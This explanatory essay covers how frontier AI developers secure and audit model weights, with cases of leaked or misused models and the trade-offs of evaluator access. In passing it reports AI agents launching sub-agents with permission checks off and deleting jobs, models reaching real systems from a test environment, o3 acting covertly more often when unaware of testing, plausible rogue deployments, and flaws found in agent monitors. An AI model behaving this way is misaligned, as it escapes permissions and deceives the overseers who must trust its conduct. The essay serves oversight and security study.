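ASL-3 also excludes the most dangerous thieves: government programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition requires no special skill, so John Walker and Jerry Whitworth would both have met it through the access their jobs gave them.

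The exclusion means that Anthropic does not claim its controls would stop an insider, although an insider would still have to get past the second employee and the data limits. It is hard to tell how many people the exclusion covers. It could be a few engineers, or everyone at Anthropic and its cloud suppliers who can reach the machines.

Some of the insiders are now AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee, whose AI use the company was not logging, who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. The company learned of the problem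 only because the jobs were gone, whereas copying a file would have left nothing missing.

Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company also wants central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and plans to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. If that AI is itself a Claude model, Anthropic will need a way to check that it reports faithfully on other Claude models.

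### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on securing model weights that gave developers and governments a common scale of five security levels. Each level reflects which attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks |
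| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The very best of these institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

(SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 belong to different scales, despite their names.)

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay that argues for stronger protection, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. This is one writer's judgement, not an inspection result. The rating may be too high for Anthropic, because SL3 covers insider threats and Anthropic excludes the insiders with the best access. But some of Anthropic's controls go further than SL3 requires. According to the essay, the company's rule about pre-approved software is an SL4 measure, and its limits on outgoing data are a step towards SL4, which would enforce them in hardware.

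The scale also appears in company policies. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers and finds that eleven cover the security of weights. The exception is the South Korean company Naver. METR's sample policy, which developers can adapt, sets SL3 as the goal for a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself.

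Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends SL4 for the whole industry once models become more capable, but doesn't include it among the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their security, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some merit, since a thief who can't get into one company may steal a similar model from another. But better security still protects the company that adopts it, and the argument is weakest for a developer whose model is well ahead of its rivals'.

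Anthropic's own targets are less definite. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks, which have no connection to the internet, would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to find out how much such networks would slow down its researchers. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had given less attention to the accompanying physical security. It had also built a system that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that someone had swapped or altered the model.

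The need for better protection will probably grow. The August report notes that developers are adding computers at many suppliers, some with better security than others. Developers are also making it harder to imitate a model by collecting its answers, and they are checking customers more carefully. Both measures make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

### Company testers and hired outsiders

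Most developers have a security team that tries to break the developer's defences. The team knows the systems and can retest a repair the next day, and nobody else has to learn where the weak points are. But the team is judging its own organisation's security, as the German naval communications service was when it had to decide whether its ciphers had failed.

A company can also hire outside testers. They could try to remove a dummy file the size of the real weights, so they would not need access to the real ones. Developers pay outside auditors to certify their general security against standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. These certificates are useful, but the standards were not written with multi-terabyte weights or foreign intelligence services in mind.

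Some evidence on how insiders and outsiders compare comes from tests of other safeguards. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could get past the filters that block help with biological weapons. It then gave its own automated system the same eight questions the outsiders had faced, against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter generation, and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic designed and judged this comparison, but the margin is large enough to suggest that a company with good tools can find more weaknesses than outsiders who see only the finished product.

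Outside testers do better when they have access to a company's internal systems. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The tester did not need a copy of the model weights to find these vulnerabilities.

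### An internal audit function

A third possibility, between the security team and an outside firm, is an internal audit department, whose staff work for the company but report to its board instead of to the managers they inspect. Banks and publicly listed companies commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses how one might work at an AI developer.

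An audit can examine the model itself, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. Checks on how weights are protected are audits of the systems, so auditors can draw on ordinary computer security experience and need less specialist knowledge of AI. The findings also stay valid longer than the results of model tests, because networks and access rules change more slowly than the methods people use to trick models.

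An audit of paperwork alone would not be enough. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had documented its risks and written policies for handling incidents, but it had not repaired flaws it knew about. If an AI developer's rules require a second approval to open the weights, an auditor could pick a sample of occasions when someone opened them and check whether each one had that approval.

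The paper compares three ways of staffing the work. The ratings in the table are the researchers' own judgements of the risk in each.

| Staffing | Independence | Expertise | Information security | Cost and flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees only | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Employees with outside specialists | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outside firm only | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

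Employees can inspect sensitive systems without sending information out of the company, but the public may feel that the company is judging its own work. Employees might also end up auditing controls they recently helped to build, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a waiting period for people who move from technical teams. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about the company and may want to sell it other services.

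The researchers prefer the mixed arrangement, in which a chief auditor on staff brings in specialists and decides what each may see. For instance, employees alone might handle the most sensitive records, while outsiders ask questions and receive confirmed answers. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models largely in this way, asking the company about a detailed set of assumptions instead of inspecting all the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but the outsider has to trust whoever gives the answers, much as the firm that examined Eddie Tipton's software had to trust the lottery association.

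The "high" rating for an outside firm may be too pessimistic for weight security, because a firm can audit custody without a copy of the weights. The auditor would still learn where a developer's defences have gaps. A list of those gaps would be very useful to a thief, so somebody has to guard the audit findings as secret material too.

Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year. That may be too infrequent for frontier developers, which release a major model about every 110 days and can double their staff in a year. More frequent audits take time from the people who maintain the defences, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve twice-yearly or quarterly audits for the highest risks and for the period after a serious incident. A limited review of a new problem could take six to eight weeks. Software could also check some controls continuously, and access logs seem well suited to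 this.

An internal auditor can only be as independent as the board allows, and that independence could be hard to secure in a young company whose founders still run it. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can do most AI research, developers have controls that even a chief executive could not evade. An auditor whose career depends on that chief executive would be badly placed to test those controls. Employees at the Huawei centre in Banbury showed that staff can criticise their own company severely, but they had the backing of an oversight board led by a government official.

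### Independent auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to examine whole companies, including how they protect their weights. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it considers the best of current practice, auditors examine a particular system over a limited period and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which it recommends that the leading developers adopt soon, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

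Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting secrets by letting only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. They want new ways of paying for audits, because an auditor who depends on fees from the company being audited has the same incentive to be lenient as an American voting-machine laboratory. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from the proposal, but the comparison with financial audits does not depend on trusting them.

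Anthropic has tried a limited form of outside review. METR read the February 2026 Risk Report and some private material, and examined the report's section on the risks of AI that automates research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. It is a good sign that METR publicly disagreed with the company that gave it access. But METR was judging an argument about what the models could do, and did not test whether anyone could steal them.

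In April 2026, a revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer. American voting-machine manufacturers can choose a testing laboratory without such approval.

### Laws and voluntary rules

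Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the sample policy with the SL3 goal, draws mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. The chapter's protections for unreleased weights include encryption, limits on unmonitored staff access and measures against insiders. A developer does not have to apply these protections to a model if a better one is already free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker one.

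The sample policy also promises outside evaluators access to the company's most capable models, but for model evaluations, not custody audits. The Code requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking the company's overall risk management and to report the results to the board. According to Gomez and colleagues, it lets signatories choose an internal department or an outside firm for this role.

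California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not require the developer to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. Before then, the main American commitment to outside auditing is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

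| Rule | Does it cover weight security? | Does it require an outsider to check that security? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for most advanced unreleased models | The company may choose an internal or outside checker for its overall risk management |
| California SB 53 | Yes, in the company's published framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, broadly as in California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on the scope of the audit | Annual independent audits from 2028, if their scope includes it |
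| White House accord | Depends on which internal controls the auditor examines | An external auditor, but only voluntarily |

These rules do little if the developer never notices a theft. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would count the unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident even if no one had been harmed. But a company can report only the thefts it knows about, so an auditor would need to test whether its logs and alarms would detect one.

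The auditor also needs a standard to judge the company by. If the standard is the company's own policy, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed every rule, even though the policy didn't cover attacks by foreign governments or by the employees with the most access. An auditor using RAND's scale would have to say which attackers the company could stop. That would be more useful but harder to judge, and the auditor would need people who know how intelligence services break into networks, many of whom work for governments.

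## AI models that leaked through outside parties

An AI developer's controls protect a model only while it stays on the developer's systems. Developers share models with researchers, customers and contractors, either by sending a copy of the weights or by letting them use the model online. In 2023 and 2024, people posted the weights of two shared models on the internet, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. In 2026, a small group used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission, reportedly through a contractor, but nobody has reported a theft of its weights.

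### The researchers who received LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let outsiders use their newest models only online, but Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA's weights. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta considered each application separately. Academics, industrial research laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply for a non-commercial research licence.

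Early in March, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to remove. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own page on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

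The largest of the four models had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they would take up about 130 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit home connection can download in about three hours. A limit on outgoing data, one of Anthropic's main defences against theft, would not have helped Meta, because Meta was sending the files out deliberately.

Meta told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but did not say whether a researcher had leaked the files or an impostor had obtained them. It asked GitHub to remove at least one copy, and that page went offline. The torrent did not depend on GitHub, so removing the page could only make the files a little harder to find. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", because it was still relatively closed to the general public but available to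 any malicious person who looked for it.

Meta wanted the researchers to help it "evaluate and improve" its models, so they were partly checkers. Meta checked who they were before sending them the files, but it is unclear whether anyone later checked how they stored the files.

In a letter on 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, how many researchers Meta had approved to use LLaMA, how it had vetted them and what safeguards it had used against a leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model online or in a restricted environment that it ran. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Hawley's office, repeated the senators' view that the vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". They did not yet have Meta's answers, so they based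 this view on its public documents and how quickly the files had leaked.

The senators accepted the case for sharing weights, since researchers with the full model can run tests that are hard to run on a closed one. The actual misuse they cited was fairly minor, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. But Meta could not see what people did with their copies, so more serious misuse might have gone unnoticed.

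Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat. Meta does not seem to have published a written reply. The leak evidently did not persuade Meta that it had shared too much. The company had already said after the leak that it would not end its open research (Fortune, 2023), and later in June VentureBeat described plans for a commercial version of LLaMA.

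*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classifies the leak of Meta's model as accidental exposure. That describes Meta's part in the leak, but whoever posted the link on 4chan presumably did so on purpose. Better file handling at Meta would not have stopped a recipient who wanted the model to be public.

### An early-access copy of a Mistral model

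On about 28 January 2024 someone posted an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Its instructions for use matched those of Mistral's models, and some people suspected that Mistral had leaked it for publicity. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a statement on the social network X, which VentureBeat quotes.

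According to Mensch, the leaked model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised, or shrunk by storing each number less precisely. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a copy came from.

Mensch did not name the customer or publish the terms. He said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the restrictions may have been loose. The customer presumably wanted the model for its own business and was not acting as a checker. There is no public sign that anyone had inspected the customer's security.

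A watermark works rather like the serial number on a registered code book. It can help a developer trace a leak and may deter an employee who knows about it, but it does not stop others from running the model. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer.

Mensch left a request titled *Might consider attribution* on the files' Hugging Face page, but Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face remove them. Dozens of users replied, and one pointed out that people had already converted the files several times into a more precise format, so a takedown would probably have achieved little.

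Another user noted that these converted weights were worse than Mistral's originals, because conversion cannot restore detail that quantising has removed. Mistral had given its customer only a quantised copy and kept the best version to itself. This precaution suits a customer who can manage with a slightly worse model, but it suits a safety evaluator less well, because tests of the quantised copy might miss something that the full model can do.

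### The group that used Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and mentions about 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them $100 million in usage credits. They were paying to use the model, and no report suggests that they received its weights.

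On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Anthropic responded the next day. The table lists Anthropic's statements separately from Bloomberg's account. Both are as relayed by SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

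| Question | What Anthropic confirmed | What Bloomberg reported |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use Mythos? | It was investigating a report that they had | Yes, regularly, and they demonstrated it live |
| How did they reach it? | The report concerned the environment of an outside vendor | Through a contractor's employee, with information from an earlier breach at another company |
| Did they reach anything else? | It had found no sign of activity beyond the vendor or any effect on its own systems | The source claimed that they could use other unreleased Anthropic models |
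| What did they do with it? | It did not say | The source said they had avoided cybersecurity work |

The demonstration makes it likely that the group was using Mythos. The claim about other models is weaker, because it rests on one unnamed source. Neither Anthropic nor Bloomberg's source said that anyone had copied the weights.

The contractor's job matters because a leak by an evaluator would be evidence against outside checking. SiliconANGLE describes the company as one that "evaluates Anthropic models", but the other accounts do not confirm this. The Next Web calls it a contractor working with Anthropic, and CBS News notes that Anthropic uses vendors to help develop its models. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, quotes a newspaper report that AI companies commonly use contractors for model testing, but that it was unclear which vendor was involved.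 SiliconANGLE may be right, but "evaluates" could also cover routine work such as rating a model's answers, which is very different from an independent safety assessment.

It is also unclear how the investigation ended or whether Anthropic has published a result. If it has not, outsiders cannot know how long the group kept its access, whether the vendor broke its agreement, or who was supposed to inspect the vendor's security. The Next Web blames a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. That explanation fits what Anthropic has confirmed, but the vendor has not given its account.

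### Losing weights and losing access

A developer cannot recall leaked weights, but it can cut off someone who only uses the model on the developer's systems, much as the US Navy could replace a daily key it knew was stolen.

| | Someone has copied the weights | Someone is using the model without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the misuse | Takedowns remove some copies and miss others | The developer can cancel the login or close the route |
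| Noticing the misuse | The developer cannot see private use | The developer's logs may show it |
| Altering the model | The holder can train it to stop refusing requests | The user gets the developer's version, usually with its filters |
| What is left afterwards | A working model | Whatever the user made or learned before losing access |

The group that used Claude Mythos without authorization seems to have understood that Anthropic could shut it out. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, its members kept to simple tasks such as making websites so that Anthropic would not notice them. People who had downloaded LLaMA did not need to be as careful, because they had their own copies of the model.

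But a developer can cut off access only if it knows about the misuse. The group reportedly had access to Mythos for two weeks before Bloomberg published its story. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the group still had access at that point. A hostile group could have spent those weeks collecting flaws in widely used software, and it would have kept what it found even if Anthropic had then cut off its access.

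A user can also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. The imitation is unlikely to match the original in every respect, but the original's developer cannot recall it. Large-scale distillation takes many requests, so the developer is more likely to notice it than to notice a few hobbyists making websites.

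The filters in the third row of the table are also less certain to apply to evaluators. Under the EU's Code of Practice, evaluators should receive versions without the usual safeguards where appropriate, because a filter can hide what the model is able to do. An evaluator's stolen login may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a customer's, even though the developer can cancel either.

### Whether outside evaluation causes leaks

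LLaMA's leak best supports the view that outside evaluation causes leaks, because Meta shared the weights partly so that researchers would evaluate them. But the researchers could also use the model for their own projects, and sharing weights is the riskiest kind of access. Mistral's leak came from a customer. The contractor in the Mythos case may or may not have been an evaluator.

The number of people with access may matter more than what they use it for. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak of Mythos "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The leak reportedly came through a contractor, not one of those partners, but his general argument is sound.

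If each person with access to a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing it improperly, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 evaluators and about 86% with 2,000 people at partner companies. These figures are invented, and they assume that each person acts independently, although people at one company may copy each other's bad habits. They still show why a small team of evaluators need not add much to the risk of a leak when many customers already use the model. Evaluators add relatively more risk before a model's release, when they may be the only outsiders with access, or if they hold the weights and the customers do not.

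Developers can also lose secrets through their own staff. In February 2025 US prosecutors brought new charges of economic espionage and trade secret theft against a former Google employee accused of taking information about the hardware and software of the company's AI data centres. Hurel and colleagues could not tell from the public details whether this information would let anyone reproduce a whole model. Still, such information could help a rival build one, and an employee can get it even if no outside evaluation takes place.

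Suppliers that do work other than evaluation can be careless too. One Anthropic contractor left a folder open to anyone online, with instructions on which websites its workers should use when helping to train the models. Hurel and colleagues cite press coverage that found no sign of malicious use. Stopping all outside evaluation would not have prevented this leak, because the contractor was helping to make the model.

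*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a different kind of security failure caused by evaluation, in which a misconfigured outside test environment let Anthropic's models reach the internet and enter real computer systems. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a single outside partner had built all four of the evaluations involved. This failure is a good reason to inspect how evaluators set up their tests, but it did not involve an evaluator leaking a model.

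Public cases are too few to show whether evaluators leak more often than employees or customers. Hurel and colleagues held workshops with AI developers, evaluators and security specialists, in a project that Google supported. They found that companies disclose few incidents and that there is no comprehensive system for reporting them publicly. They also warn that their examples do not necessarily come from outside evaluations.

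As with the frauds by heads of security, the known cases are probably not typical. People learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because somebody posted the files, and of the Mythos access because somebody told a journalist. Lindner argued that if an online forum had gained access to Mythos, China must have done so already. He offered no evidence, but an intelligence service that had succeeded would have kept quiet.

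Counting the evaluations that went well would help in estimating the risk of a leak, but the count would have to be large. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Even if none of those assessments caused a leak, the true risk could be just under 10% for each model, since at that rate there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through all 30 without a leak. This calculation assumes that the institute or the developer would have noticed any leak.

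## Testing an AI model without holding its weights

Most outside evaluators never receive a copy of a model's weights. The developer runs the model on its own computers, and the evaluator sends it questions and reads the answers. Without a copy, the evaluator can't leak the weights, as someone did with LLaMA's. But the developer decides which version the evaluator tests, for how long and with what tools, and it can weaken the test by restricting any of these.

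### Three levels of access

With black-box access, an evaluator sees only a model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, and white-box access gives full use of them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these types of access with the information the developer discloses to define three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

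| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Question the model, read its written reasoning, switch off its safety filters, and test versions that have had no training to refuse requests | The model's standing instructions, the broad topics in its training data, and brief statements about the company's own tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
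| AL2 (grey-box) | Retrain the model on the evaluator's own examples, and see how likely it was to choose each word | Its tool settings, and how the company ran its own tests | Models that are much more capable than earlier ones |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change the signals inside the model as it works, and retrain it towards any goal | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Models whose release depends on the results |

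Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 100 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with grey-box access can write out the dangerous answer, look up the probability the model assigns to each word, and multiply these probabilities. The result is the chance of that exact wording, though the same idea might be worded in many other ways.

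Retraining helps when a model fails a test and the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or is holding back. If a little retraining brings the ability out, someone who stole the weights could probably do the same.

White-box access can reveal faults that questioning a model is unlikely to find. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts only on a particular trigger, as in Eddie Tipton's lottery generators. But the evidence for white-box testing comes mainly from models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box testing on a closed model.

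Access can also reduce false positives, in which an evaluator overestimates a danger. An evaluator with several weeks can rerun a test that gave a surprising result, and one who has read the developer's own test reports can look into why their results differ from the developer's.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which would make black-box access the minimum, though they accept that others may read the Code differently. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Code also provides for access to a model's internal components where appropriate, so black-box access would not always be enough. The Code is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for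 most evaluations.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can now tell when they are probably in a test, and behave better as a result. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) uses this "evaluation awareness" as its main argument for letting outsiders see a model's internals. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wrote the piece with AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI developers.

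Working with OpenAI, Apollo tested whether the model o3 would take covert actions. The researchers could edit the reasoning that o3 wrote before acting. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the higher rates are closer to how o3 behaves in real use, an ordinary test could miss much of the misbehaviour.

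An evaluator can't always tell from a model's written reasoning whether the model thinks it is being tested. Anthropic found evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning 0.8% of the time. When it searched the model's internal signals, it found unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time. Outsiders with black-box access could not have discovered this difference or checked Anthropic's figure.

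Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to be able to read these signals and retrain the model. It also wants them to have any tool the developer uses to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests. More generally, it argues that outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from such a rule, but the experiments support its main point. They show less clearly how far to trust the new methods. Signals that seem to show the model knows it is being tested might partly reflect the subject of the question, and suppressing them might change the model's behaviour for some other reason. White-box access gives an evaluator more evidence, but someone still has to interpret it. None of these methods requires the evaluator to take away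 a copy of the weights.

### The developers' security concern

Developers worry that deeper access to their models will make theft and tampering easier. Hurel and colleagues studied this for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, drawing on the views of 39 experts. Their report sorts the risks into seven categories. Google, which supported the project, may have wanted it to take developers' security concerns seriously, but the report also warns that strict limits on access can prevent useful tests.

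| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Model theft | A thief copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model |
| Model manipulation | An attacker adds a backdoor or removes safety controls |
| Safety bypass | A user finds a way around the model's refusals |
| Accidental exposure | An employee leaves sensitive files open to the public |
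| Credential compromise | An attacker steals an evaluator's login |
| Access persistence | An evaluator's account still works after the test has ended |

RUSI's access-risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, not that an attack is likely. The ratings are the experts' judgements, not measured rates.

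The matrix rates sending questions to a model as a medium risk for model theft, because a thief could collect the answers for distillation. Reading the model's internals is rated high, because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. Changing the internals is a high risk for model manipulation, because it lets someone insert a backdoor directly.

The matrix's high rating for reading internals needs careful interpretation because it covers reading both the weights and the model's internal signals. An evaluator looking for signs of deception may need only the signals. Sharing these still carries risk, since Charnock and colleagues cite research in which people worked out parts of a model's design from its outputs, and fuller access could reveal more. But a developer can limit how much data an evaluator collects and keep the weights on its own servers. It can also let the evaluator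 retrain a separate copy of the model and delete it afterwards, so that no customer uses the altered version.

Black-box access also has a high risk rating, for safety bypass. An evaluator's notes on getting past the filters therefore need guarding, like an auditor's list of security gaps. Some of the other risks are easier to reduce. For example, an account that expires automatically at the end of a test removes most of the risk of access persistence.

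### Interfaces and on-site work

The simplest way for a developer to give an evaluator deeper access while keeping custody of the weights is to run an interface that takes the evaluator's requests. The evaluator might ask for the signals at a certain point in the model for a thousand different questions. The developer's computers run the model and return those signals. The developer can log every request and block any that would reveal too much.

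The developer can see the questions, which weakens the test. It could train the next model to do well on them, or treat the evaluator's account differently from an ordinary customer's. Even an honest developer might accidentally include the questions in its training data, which would make the test useless. An evaluator could keep some questions back, but would have to reveal them to use them.

On-site work suits evaluators who need access to code, records and staff as well as the model. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers could read internal code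 and documents and speak to some technical staff.

As in the Skipjack review of 1993, testing a model without holding its weights keeps the secret in one place but makes outside testers depend on the secret's owner for equipment. They also depend on the developer to describe honestly what they haven't seen.

### An evaluation in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is hardware that can run a computation on two parties' data without letting either party read the other's, even if one of them owns the machine. This lets an evaluator keep its questions secret while the developer keeps the model's weights secret. For example, a government institute might want to test an unreleased model on 500 multiple-choice questions about dangerous viruses without making the questions public.

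1. The institute writes a short program that asks the questions and counts the correct answers. The developer reads the program to make sure that it can't send out the weights. Both parties record its hash.
2. The enclave loads the program. Its processor calculates the hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both parties check the signature and compare the hash with their own record.
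3. The developer encrypts the weights and the institute encrypts the questions, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the model and releases the score, such as 340 out of 500, along with a hash of the weights. It then erases the weights and the questions.

| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The test program and the score | The questions |
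| Institute | The score and a hash of the weights | The weights and the individual answers |
| Owner of the machine | That a test took place, and roughly how long it took | The weights and the questions |

The hash lets the institute check later whether the developer released the model it submitted, without revealing the weights. The developer could still submit a weaker model and release a stronger one. To catch that, someone would have to calculate the hash of the weights that customers use.

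The institute also has to choose its questions carefully before the test, because it sees only the total. This method suits a fixed examination better than an open-ended search, in which an evaluator reads a strange answer and decides what to ask next. The enclave could release full answers, but the developer would have to accept more information leaving it.

Both parties also have to trust the chip. Hurel and colleagues list side-channel attacks, in which someone infers a secret from signs such as a machine's timing or power use, as a medium risk for model theft. A frontier model runs on many chips, so the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require every party to be online at the same time. They think the technology probably has to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate before evaluators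 can rely on it at scale.

Cryptographic proofs could provide some of the same protections without a special chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights and then prove that a particular answer came from those weights. This would stop the developer from secretly substituting another model, although it could still see the questions. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, and Charnock and colleagues expect the same problems of scale as with enclaves.

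Most evaluators will therefore probably keep using interfaces and on-site work for some time. An enclave seems most useful for a small, fixed set of questions that would be dangerous to show to anyone, including the developer.

### METR's report and government tests

In February and March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also disclosed how they used and monitored AI agents in their own work.

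METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. It based this conclusion on both its own tests and the companies' information, because tests alone could show what an agent was able to do but not whether anyone at the company would have noticed.

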